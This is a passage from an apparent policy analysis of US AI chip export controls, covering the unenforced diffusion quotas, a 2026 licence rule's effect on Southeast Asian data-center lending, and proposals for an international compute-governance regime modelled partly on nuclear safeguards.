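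Every country in the middle group had the same quota, whatever its population, so India would have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Singapore one for every 120. A government could double its quota only by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States.

CSIS sees the quotas as an admission that BIS could not track every chip. Fewer chips in these countries would leave smugglers with fewer to send on to China. But the rule was also meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, and a fixed quota would have held them back more each year. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a quota of 50,000 H100e would fall to about one thirty-sixth of its original share of the total in three years.

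BIS never enforced the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The rule still shows who decides which countries are favoured. The favoured group included every other G7 member but left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. Poles had no vote when one American administration put Poland in the middle group during its last week in office, or when the next administration abandoned the plan four months later.

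### Five countries under licence

The licence requirement of November 2026 is in force, unlike the quotas. Of the five countries it covers, Malaysia probably has the most at stake. Data centers and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, as Mustaffa reports in *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

Lenders reacted within a week. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) cites a Bloomberg story reporting that by 25 November four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though there were no reports of cancellations. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) describes four loans that add up to the same amount. The largest, $6.6 billion, is for Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital and whose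 main link to China is ByteDance. The smallest, $300 million, is for a data center in Thailand, and one fund has withdrawn from it.

The rule targets data centers that serve large Chinese companies, so a delay to Bridge's loan is roughly what it was meant to cause. The Indonesian company Zankore, which the telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, is a more troubling case. In September it signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Nvidia chips and cloud computing. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that Zankore has not yet drawn on the loan. Its lenders want to know whether it can lawfully import the chips and use them in Indonesia, and what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws a licence.

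The disruption also extends beyond the five countries. Lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian company, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea was one of the 18 favoured allies in 2025, but the remote-access rule applies worldwide.

Local banks share the risk. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) calculates that Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% of the syndicated loans (loans shared among several lenders) for the region's data centers since 2023, compared with 19% from European banks and 12% from Chinese ones. A Singapore lawyer told Reuters, in the story carried by AsiaOne, that a data center operator that loses its biggest Chinese customer may still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction work and interest.

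Some of these projects might have failed anyway. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) says that the Malaysian industry already faced questions about its financing and returns. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. But part of that capacity was speculative. The same person said that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, sometimes expecting to earn more from this than they would pay in penalties if they never used it.

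Lenders have not abandoned the region either. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers from January to 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025. Most of that money came before the rule, so it is a poor guide to next year. BIS's first licence decisions will matter more, because a refusal threatens a project much more than a few months' delay does.

The delayed loans are all for projects in Asia, but Brazil has large plans too. In early 2025, CSIS described a proposal by Scala Data Centers for a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" that would cost more than $90 billion. The site is next to an idle 3-gigawatt substation, with undeveloped wind and hydroelectric power nearby. Scala would need a lot of outside money, and the licence requirement gives lenders another reason to hesitate.

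### How the governments responded

The four Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). A Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centers and said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Malaysia said its data centers must comply with the rule (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and later told them not to host or serve the seven companies Washington had blacklisted in the Megaspeed case.

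A government that needs American chips has a good reason not to criticise the agency that licenses them, so these statements should not be read as consent. CSIS predicted in 2025 that countries in the middle group would accept American restrictions in public and resent them in private. But the governments may also mean what they say, because smuggling damages their reputations and scares off legitimate investors.

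Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with no processors. BIS could take the empty racks as evidence that chips were going missing in Indonesia, but an Indonesian official could just as fairly ask why the country was listed after cooperating with an American investigation.

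### The advantage for American operators

The November rule exempts American-owned buyers in the five countries. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to suffer least, and some corporate customers may move to them to be sure of getting the latest chips. Thai operators will have to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the chips and whether the customer rents them out again. The source may have a stake, but the exemption clearly favours American companies.

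Waiting for a licence can put a local company at a disadvantage even if BIS eventually grants it. Suppose a Thai operator and Amazon each order 1,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, and the Thai operator waits four months longer for its licence. It loses about $8.6 million in revenue if it could have rented out every chip around the clock, and its customers may sign with Amazon in the meantime.

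American owners can lose too. Garcia Herrero notes that American private equity firms own four of the 10 largest data center companies in the region and are considering selling all four, probably now at lower prices. Local landlords may do better than local cloud companies. About 84% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity is in buildings whose owners rent space to others. A Malaysian landlord who loses ByteDance could rent the space to Microsoft, but a Malaysian company that buys its own chips and rents out computing power has no such alternative.

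The effect on people who use AI in these countries is less clear. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the working data center capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, and it is over 45% in Malaysia and Thailand even by the lower estimate. Chips that ByteDance rents in Johor do little for a Malaysian hospital. If Chinese tenants leave and their chips stay, the hospital might be able to rent computing power more cheaply. Malaysia would lose investment, tax revenue and jobs, which is a different harm from losing access to AI.

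### Controls or a lack of money and electricity?

AI computing power was highly concentrated before any quota existed. Using SemiAnalysis data from early 2025, CSIS found that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States, and over three-quarters was in the United States and the favoured allies combined. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. CSIS's figures are based on where data centers are located, while Woodward and Rogoyski's is about who controls the computing power, which can differ from location, as when an American company controls chips in a Malaysian data center.

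The controls cannot explain most of this concentration. Buyers outside China and the 40 or so other countries that the 2023 rule covered generally needed no American licence for advanced chips, and the quotas never took effect. Countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil could have bought far more chips in those years if they had had the money, the data centers and the customers.

No one can say how many poorer countries would have reached the quota, because BIS last updated its public tally in January 2025, before companies had to comply. Planned data centers give a rough idea. A full quota of chips like those in the Supermicro smuggling case would need under 40 megawatts. Malaysia expected to have about 3,500 megawatts of data centers by 2027, nearly half of them suitable for the most advanced AI chips. India planned about 3,000 megawatts.

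CSIS singles out seven middle-group countries whose plans the quota could have disrupted: Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Three are rich, and none is among the world's poorest. Other countries might also have passed 40 megawatts, but only four in the middle group planned more than 1,000 megawatts, compared with nine of the 18 favoured allies.

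Price would have limited most buyers in poor countries much more than the quota. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 per H100, the largest order that needed no licence would have cost over $42 million, not counting the building, electricity or staff. A university that could afford 50 chips would have been far below both the licensing threshold and the quota.

Electricity can be an obstacle to building data centers even in a rich country. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, after projections showed that data centers could use 12% of its electricity by 2030, and has allowed only modest growth since. Brazil has plenty of power for Scala's project, so money is the bigger obstacle. Malaysia had power, investors and customers, and its data center capacity was growing fast from only 100 megawatts in 2023. The controls therefore do the most harm to countries that have overcome the other obstacles,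 mainly middle-income countries trying to catch up.

But export controls can contribute to a shortage of capital. Zankore had found its lenders before the November rule made them hesitate. In a table of investment, a project like this would look the same as one that had failed to raise enough money, although American policy was part of the reason. Chips are also scarce, so a small buyer in a poor country might wait a long time for them even if no government required a licence.

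A quota can also be unfair to a country that would never reach it. CSIS contrasts telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" with telling it "you are not allowed to try". This objection concerns status rather than computing power, so it applies even if much of the quota goes unused. It applies less strongly to the November rule, which requires a licence but sets no country ceilings.

### What a European workshop found

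In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) asked experts from universities, industry and government how chip policy affects smaller economies. They held a two-day workshop in a European country in early 2025, where participants mapped the chip supply chain, rated its risks, imagined an ideal future for the industry and proposed ways to get there. The researchers analysed about two hours of group work from each day.

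One of their three main findings concerns a "knowledge divide", in which export controls and the high cost of entering the chip industry together exclude smaller economies from shaping AI. A country without factories or advanced chips trains fewer engineers, which makes it less likely to attract a factory. The participants suggested measures such as public money for open-source hardware designs.

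The study shows how such a cycle could work, but it is weak evidence that export controls cause it. The participants named high costs and export controls together, and the workshop could not measure how much each contributes. They were experts giving their views on smaller economies, and the researchers did not select them for having lost access to chips. Two of the researchers had ties to the industry, one at Sony AI and one at the German chipmaker Infineon at the time. That may have given the workshop better technical knowledge, but it does not replace accounts from organisations in smaller economies, such as a start-up in Jakarta or a university in Nairobi.

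Arnez-Jordan and colleagues also discuss people whom the dispute over access tends to leave out. When governments each want their own chip industry, they build more factories, which use large amounts of water, energy and hazardous chemicals. The paper cites a survey of chip workplaces in which only 29% of the chemical constituents had official exposure limits. If the controls lead China to build factories it would not otherwise have built, the workers and neighbours of those factories bear some of the harm. The study does not estimate how large that harm is.

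### What outsiders could say, and to whom

Anyone, including a foreign government, could comment on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying, and said it had delayed compliance partly so that people could comment first. The official record lists 67 comments, fewer than the number of countries that would have had a quota.

The White House said that officials had also spent ten months consulting members of Congress, industry and "foreign allies and partners". The American chip industry's lobby group, SIA (2025), objected that the government had written the rule "without formal industry consultation". Both statements may be true, because officials can consult companies privately without publishing a proposal or answering objections. But if the lobby group that represents Nvidia felt excluded, a cloud company in Brazil had little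 chance of influencing the text.

Outsiders had less say in November 2026, when they could comment only after the licence requirement had begun. By the time BIS makes any changes, some lenders and customers may have gone elsewhere.

Negotiation works better for governments that have something to offer. The Gulf states have cheap energy and governments that can wait years for a return on investment, and American AI companies want both. Before 2025 the UAE needed a licence for any purchase of advanced chips. It spent months negotiating deals such as a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, and secured a memorandum of understanding with the United States. CSIS thought the UAE would welcome the AI Diffusion Rule because it offered a clear way to buy more chips.

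Such deals do not give every partner lasting protection. Malaysia and Thailand signed trade agreements with President Trump on 26 October 2025 that dealt with minerals for chips and data centers, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Thirteen months later, BIS put both countries under the new licence requirement. A poor country without minerals, cheap energy or large investment funds would have even less influence. A government that does win a deal may use the chips for its own projects, which does little for universities or companies it does not favour.

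### When allies lost access too

In June 2026 even the closest American allies found that they could lose access to AI overnight. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order was reportedly a response to the models' ability to find serious security flaws. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government agencies in allied countries had no warning and no right to compensation under their contracts.

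This order covered models rather than chips, and it applied equally to ministries in Paris and Brasília. France had been one of the 18 favoured allies a year earlier, but that status concerned access to hardware. The order also applied to users who had never bought an American chip.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that few countries could respond by training their own frontier models, because the cost rises so quickly. A more realistic aim is to run existing models on computers the country controls, with open-weight models as a reserve. That requires far fewer chips than training, but someone local has to own them. If the November rule leads Thai customers to rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead of a Thai company, they may still get all the computing power they need, but they will depend on Washington for the chips as well as the models.

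## Whether an inclusive international regime could replace the controls

Countries that depend on Washington for both chips and models have good reason to want rules they helped to write. To replace the American controls, such rules would have to keep computing power from dangerous uses at least as well as BIS does, and give the countries they bind a say and a fair chance to buy chips. Most proposals meet one of these two requirements better than the other.

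### Who would join and what they would get

Belfield proposes making export controls part of a shared international system. An International AI Agency would write standards for training frontier models safely and protecting them from theft, and would check whether countries enforced them. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country that failed the check until it fixed the problems.

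The agreement could start with very few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply. Belfield would begin with a register of advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Other countries would then have a reason to join, since members get chips. But he thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Its first members might therefore be mostly the governments that apply the controls now, though they would have a common standard for refusing a sale.

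*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt large training runs anywhere in the world. A Global AI Oversight Council would set the limit on training, decide which goods to control and sort buyers into classes. Chips would have limits built in, and regulators could seize chips or fine data centers that broke the rules. Proposals of this kind often set the first ceiling at 10^25 calculations. Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took twice that, so the ceiling would rule out even a model released in 2023.

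The council could sit under the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) or the United Nations, but each would leave out at least one important party. The G7 excludes Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China. The OECD includes the Netherlands and South Korea, but neither Taiwan nor China. A UN body could include China, but Taiwan is not a UN member. Diplomats have solved a similar problem before, through a special agreement with Taiwan and the United States that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants.

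A third plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start with talks between the United States and China. Governments would move AI chips into monitored facilities, and inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about two servers. BIS's November threshold for remote access is 47 times higher. The plan's lower threshold would cover the few hundred chips that a military laboratory needs, which BIS has difficulty controlling, but inspectors would also have to monitor many universities and small companies.

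Treaties about who may buy chips do little for countries that cannot afford them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with graphics processors. At a UN-backed summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to provide regional pools of processors, which would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had suggested a similar partnership, modelled partly on Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

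A pool does not have to be huge to be useful. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI. If the fund spent everything on chips and nothing on buildings or electricity, it could buy a little over 20,000 H100s at about $25,000 each. They would provide less than 0.1% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, but 2,000 research groups could have ten chips each.

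| | Secure Chips Agreement | Global training limit | Regional pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries that meet the agency's standards, probably American allies at first | Depends on whether the G7, OECD or UN hosts it | Countries in a region, with outside funders |
| Who decides | The agency sets standards and checks them; members refuse exports | The Global AI Oversight Council | Probably the funders and the host government |
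| What is restricted | Large sales of advanced chips to countries that fail the check | Training above a set amount of compute, and the sale and production of chips | Only what the pool's terms of use forbid |
| What members receive | Chips, and help with skills and infrastructure | Protection from dangerous training elsewhere | Computing time |
| How breaches come to light | Chip register, random audits, remote checks | Chip register, customer checks, audits | The operator's own records |
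| Penalty | No new chips until the country complies | Blocked training, seized chips, fines | Loss of access |

Shared pools of chips would help poorer countries most and security least. They would also be subject to the controls, since a pool in Jakarta, for example, would now need an American licence for its chips. BIS might find one well-run pool easier to approve than dozens of separate buyers, because the chips would stay in one place and the operator would know who used them. But countries using the pool would still depend on whoever hosted it.

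### The nuclear bargain

Belfield modelled his two institutions on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to pursue disarmament. Under Article III, members may export nuclear material and the equipment for processing it only if the buyer accepts inspection.

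The IAEA keeps accounts of each country's declared nuclear material, inspects plants, installs cameras, tests dust for traces of uranium and studies satellite images. It also helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council.

This system grew slowly. The first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the standard agreement for full inspections came in the early 1970s. It has also had serious failures. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, but it ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites until 1991. Inspectors had mainly checked the material Iraq declared. An AI agency that visited only registered data centers would have the same weakness.

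Many developing countries complained that the treaty fixed a hierarchy by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else gave up the option of having them. India refused to sign for this reason. Kumar adds in Völkerrechtsblog that nuclear-armed states sit permanently on the IAEA's board and have no matching duty to let inspectors verify their arsenals. Kumar still regards the agency as a "proof of concept" because it put a dangerous technology under some international oversight.

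Belfield acknowledges that people could make the same complaint about his agreement. The agreement is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, since any country could qualify by meeting the standards, whatever it had built before a certain date. Enforcement would be much less equal. Malaysia would lose its supply of chips if it broke the rules, but punishing the United States would require Taiwan to stop making chips for the country it relies on for its defence. The United States could make the scheme more credible by opening its own data centers to inspectors first.

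### Where chips differ from uranium

The comparison with nuclear controls works best for supply, because few companies make advanced chips and a stockpile soon goes out of date. Peaceful uses are much harder to tell from dangerous ones with chips than with uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same chip can be used to read X-rays or to look for flaws in a power station's software.

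The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its guide to what a bomb requires, and better software does not reduce that amount. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods alone explained that fall, a regime that started by monitoring clusters of 758 H100s would have to monitor clusters of 76 after two years, and single eight-chip servers after four, to keep catching the same models. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so the threshold would not have to drop quite so fast.

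*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but not a chip's computing power. Trained models are even harder to contain. Moonshot has already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fit on a portable drive, so no inspector could recover every copy.

The two agencies would also have different purposes. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not "further any military purpose". Belfield's adaptation for AI replaces the military clause with a duty to prevent "unsafe or insecure" development. This is realistic, because neither the US nor China is likely to give up military AI. But under this wording, a country could pass every safety check, buy chips and use them for its military.

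### What inspectors could check

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit the use of AI chips and found that the methods a treaty would need most were the least developed. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

| Readiness | What inspectors could find out or do |
|---|---|
| Now | Count the chips in a known data center, measure its electricity use, examine cloud companies' billing records |
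| Soon, with existing chips | Check a chip's location, trace its owners through a register, identify large cloud customers |
| After more research, mostly with new chips | Count a chip's calculations, confirm how a developer trained a model, switch chips off remotely |
| No reliable method yet | Find training spread thinly over many sites, police everyday use of a finished model, control copies of published weights |

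Simple inspections could detect even small numbers of missing chips at registered data centers. If an owner has secretly replaced 1% of a data center's 100,000 chips with fakes, an inspector who tests 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. This would have been a good way to check Megaspeed's warehouses, but it would not help find unregistered data centers.

Electricity use can reveal very large sites, but 758 H100s need only about a megawatt, no more than a small factory. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. These tests took place in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works when the operator tries to fool it.

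Inspectors enforcing a limit on training runs would need to know what the chips had computed. One method requires the developer to save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector picks an interval, repeats that part of the training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. A developer would find it hard to fake a consistent history. But researchers have not yet proved the method secure, and the two sides would need a computer they both trusted for the repeat run.

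New chips could enforce a limit directly. In one design, thousands of small circuits each count down an allowance and stop the chip unless it receives a new signed permission. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. That overhead looks small, but whoever signs the permissions could shut down another country's data centers by withholding them. Chinese authorities already distrusted the H20 and would be unlikely to welcome a chip openly designed to be shut off. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of governments to approve each permission, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

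A determined government could also take chips apart and alter their circuits. Ansari thinks this is less of a threat than it seems, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. A treaty could aim for chips that show signs of tampering, much as the IAEA puts seals on containers that can't be broken and repaired unnoticed. A hidden fault added at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

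Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects today's concentration of chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose such features, to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

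The second stage might be faster than that. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made in the first two years after a new requirement would provide about 91% of the total. Older chips would still be a problem, because the world had more than 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and none of them has these controls.

Training split across many sites may be a harder problem for inspectors than old hardware. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also divide a run among dozens of cloud companies so that each part stayed below the reporting limit. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale. If they do, inspectors would need cloud companies in many countries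 to share customer records.

### What governments have agreed so far

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies devoted to AI governance in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, according to UN India. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It gives Malaysia and Brazil a place to speak, but GDN Online notes that its first meeting was not intended to produce a treaty.

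At the Barbados summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem. His deadline of November 2027 is years before chips with built-in controls could be common, so the framework would have to rely on inspections, records and model tests.

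Guterres's proposal is about AI safety and would not by itself change who can buy chips. At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, came closer to that question when she said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A Malaysian company that needs an American agency's permission to buy chips cannot build AI on its own terms.

France tried a smaller group, and on 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety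 group CeSIA said the declaration lacked force, and it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even a stricter text would have had little effect on chips without the United States and China, which control most of them.

China has offered its own alternatives. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026).

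These proposals do more than the American controls to address the complaint about who has a say. But the Chinese initiatives do not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centers, and any limit on training would require that access. China's rare-earth rules also use a near-monopoly to interrupt other countries' supplies, a practice its initiative condemns.

The American government has shown little interest in outside oversight. In September, Trump and a group of technology executives signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Washington seems unlikely to accept foreign inspectors for companies it prefers to let regulate themselves.

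### Do the controls help or hurt the chances of a treaty?

Belfield thinks the controls make an agreement possible, because a country that can buy all the chips it wants has no reason to accept inspections to get them. The United Arab Emirates' long negotiations over American chips are the best evidence for this. Smaller countries with no chip industry might also accept a chip register and audits in return for chips.

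Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, accepted the controls on China but thought the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted about 150 countries, was already breeding distrust and making cooperation on safety harder. He proposed that the United States offer chips and other help to countries that cooperate on AI safety, but also suggested asking them for research data, duty-free access for American AI products and lower tariffs. Each of these demands would make it easier to dismiss the safety rules as a cover for American business.

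A bargain with China would be much harder. Beijing has turned away most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license, so offering more would not win many concessions. It might care more about foreign memory and chipmaking machines, which Chinese industry cannot yet replace. But those are the goods American officials least want to release, and they will become less useful in negotiations as CXMT and Chinese toolmakers improve.

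China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted strict nuclear limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed Iran's compliance, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The case shows that economic pressure can bring a country to accept inspectors, but also that the country may regret accepting them. American chip policy has changed too often to give Beijing much reassurance.

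Washington has already traded some controls for minerals. If it keeps doing this, it will have fewer left to trade for access to data centers or a limit on training.

The controls therefore seem to give Washington useful leverage over countries that want American chips and have no alternative, but only weak leverage over China. Their effect on trust depends a good deal on how Washington uses them. They can encourage cooperation if Washington lifts restrictions once a country meets a published standard. If it instead lifts them in return for purchases of American goods, the country will conclude that the restrictions were never about safety.

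### Would more members make the system less safe?

Adding members can paralyse a control system if each has a veto, as Russia has shown in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A chip agreement could avoid this by letting a majority decide, or by leaving the final decision on each sale to the exporting country. The nuclear system partly takes the second approach. Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a much smaller group of suppliers agrees on what to sell and to whom.

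Inspections also risk exposing trade secrets, since an inspector who checks how a company trained its model may learn things that would be valuable to a rival. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring features. That would protect secrets better, but inspectors would learn much less about the model's safety.

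A regime without China would be easier to run, and for a few years it might cover almost all the world's AI chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 even without foreign memory, roughly 1,300 times the threshold for BIS's remote-access rule. A safety agreement that left these chips out could miss one of the training runs it was meant to control. As Chinese production grows, the case for including China becomes stronger, but China can also demand more in return for joining.

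China's membership would also change the system's purpose. Chinese companies that passed the agency's checks could buy as many advanced chips as American companies. The world might be safer from careless developers, but China would develop frontier AI faster, the American lead would shrink, and the People's Liberation Army could use the better models. An inclusive regime could therefore do only part of what the controls do. It would suit a government that fears dangerous AI from any country, but would offer much less to one that mainly wants to stay ahead of China.

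### Making the existing controls fairer

Washington could meet some of Kumar's demands for public criteria, participation and review without waiting for a treaty. Shekhar accepts controls on countries that help China evade the rules, provided the United States identifies them from evidence rather than speculation. Washington would do well to start with the five countries in the November rule.

The Financial Action Task Force, an organisation of about 40 members that fights money laundering, offers a model for an inclusive regime. It publishes its standards and has experts from other countries assess how well each country meets them. A country that falls short may go on a public "grey list" with an agreed list of problems to fix. Assessors then visit to check whether it has fixed them. The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022 and left it in February 2024. Ansari notes that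 some researchers recommend this approach for overseeing compute, partly because it does not require a formal treaty.

BIS could do something similar for chips. For example, it could list a country if more than a stated share of its imported chips had gone missing, and remove it once regular location checks had accounted for 99% of its imported chips for a year. Data centers there could then show lenders when the restriction was likely to end. BIS could also let each listing lapse after a year unless it published reasons for renewing it.

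Public criteria have drawbacks. If smugglers know that BIS acts when 2% of a country's chips disappear, they may try to stay just below that level. Some evidence will come from spies or informants, and BIS could not publish it without exposing them. BIS could still give governments a summary and let a small panel with security clearance see the rest. Officials from allied countries could sit on the panel, though a Malaysian company would trust it more if some members came from countries that buy chips.

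BIS could also promise a hearing within, say, 60 days of any rule it imposes without notice, and answer the main objections in writing. It could try this with the comments on the November rule.

These changes would leave the final decision with the United States, so they would satisfy only part of the procedural complaint. The Financial Action Task Force has the same fault, since it lists countries that are not members. Fairer procedures would also not help a country that cannot afford chips. Gomes argues that restrictions work better when people have a supervised alternative, because otherwise they turn to smugglers, foreign providers and other channels that nobody can audit. Washington could offer such an alternative by approving licences for regional pools in advance, on condition that the operators keep user records and accept regular inspections.
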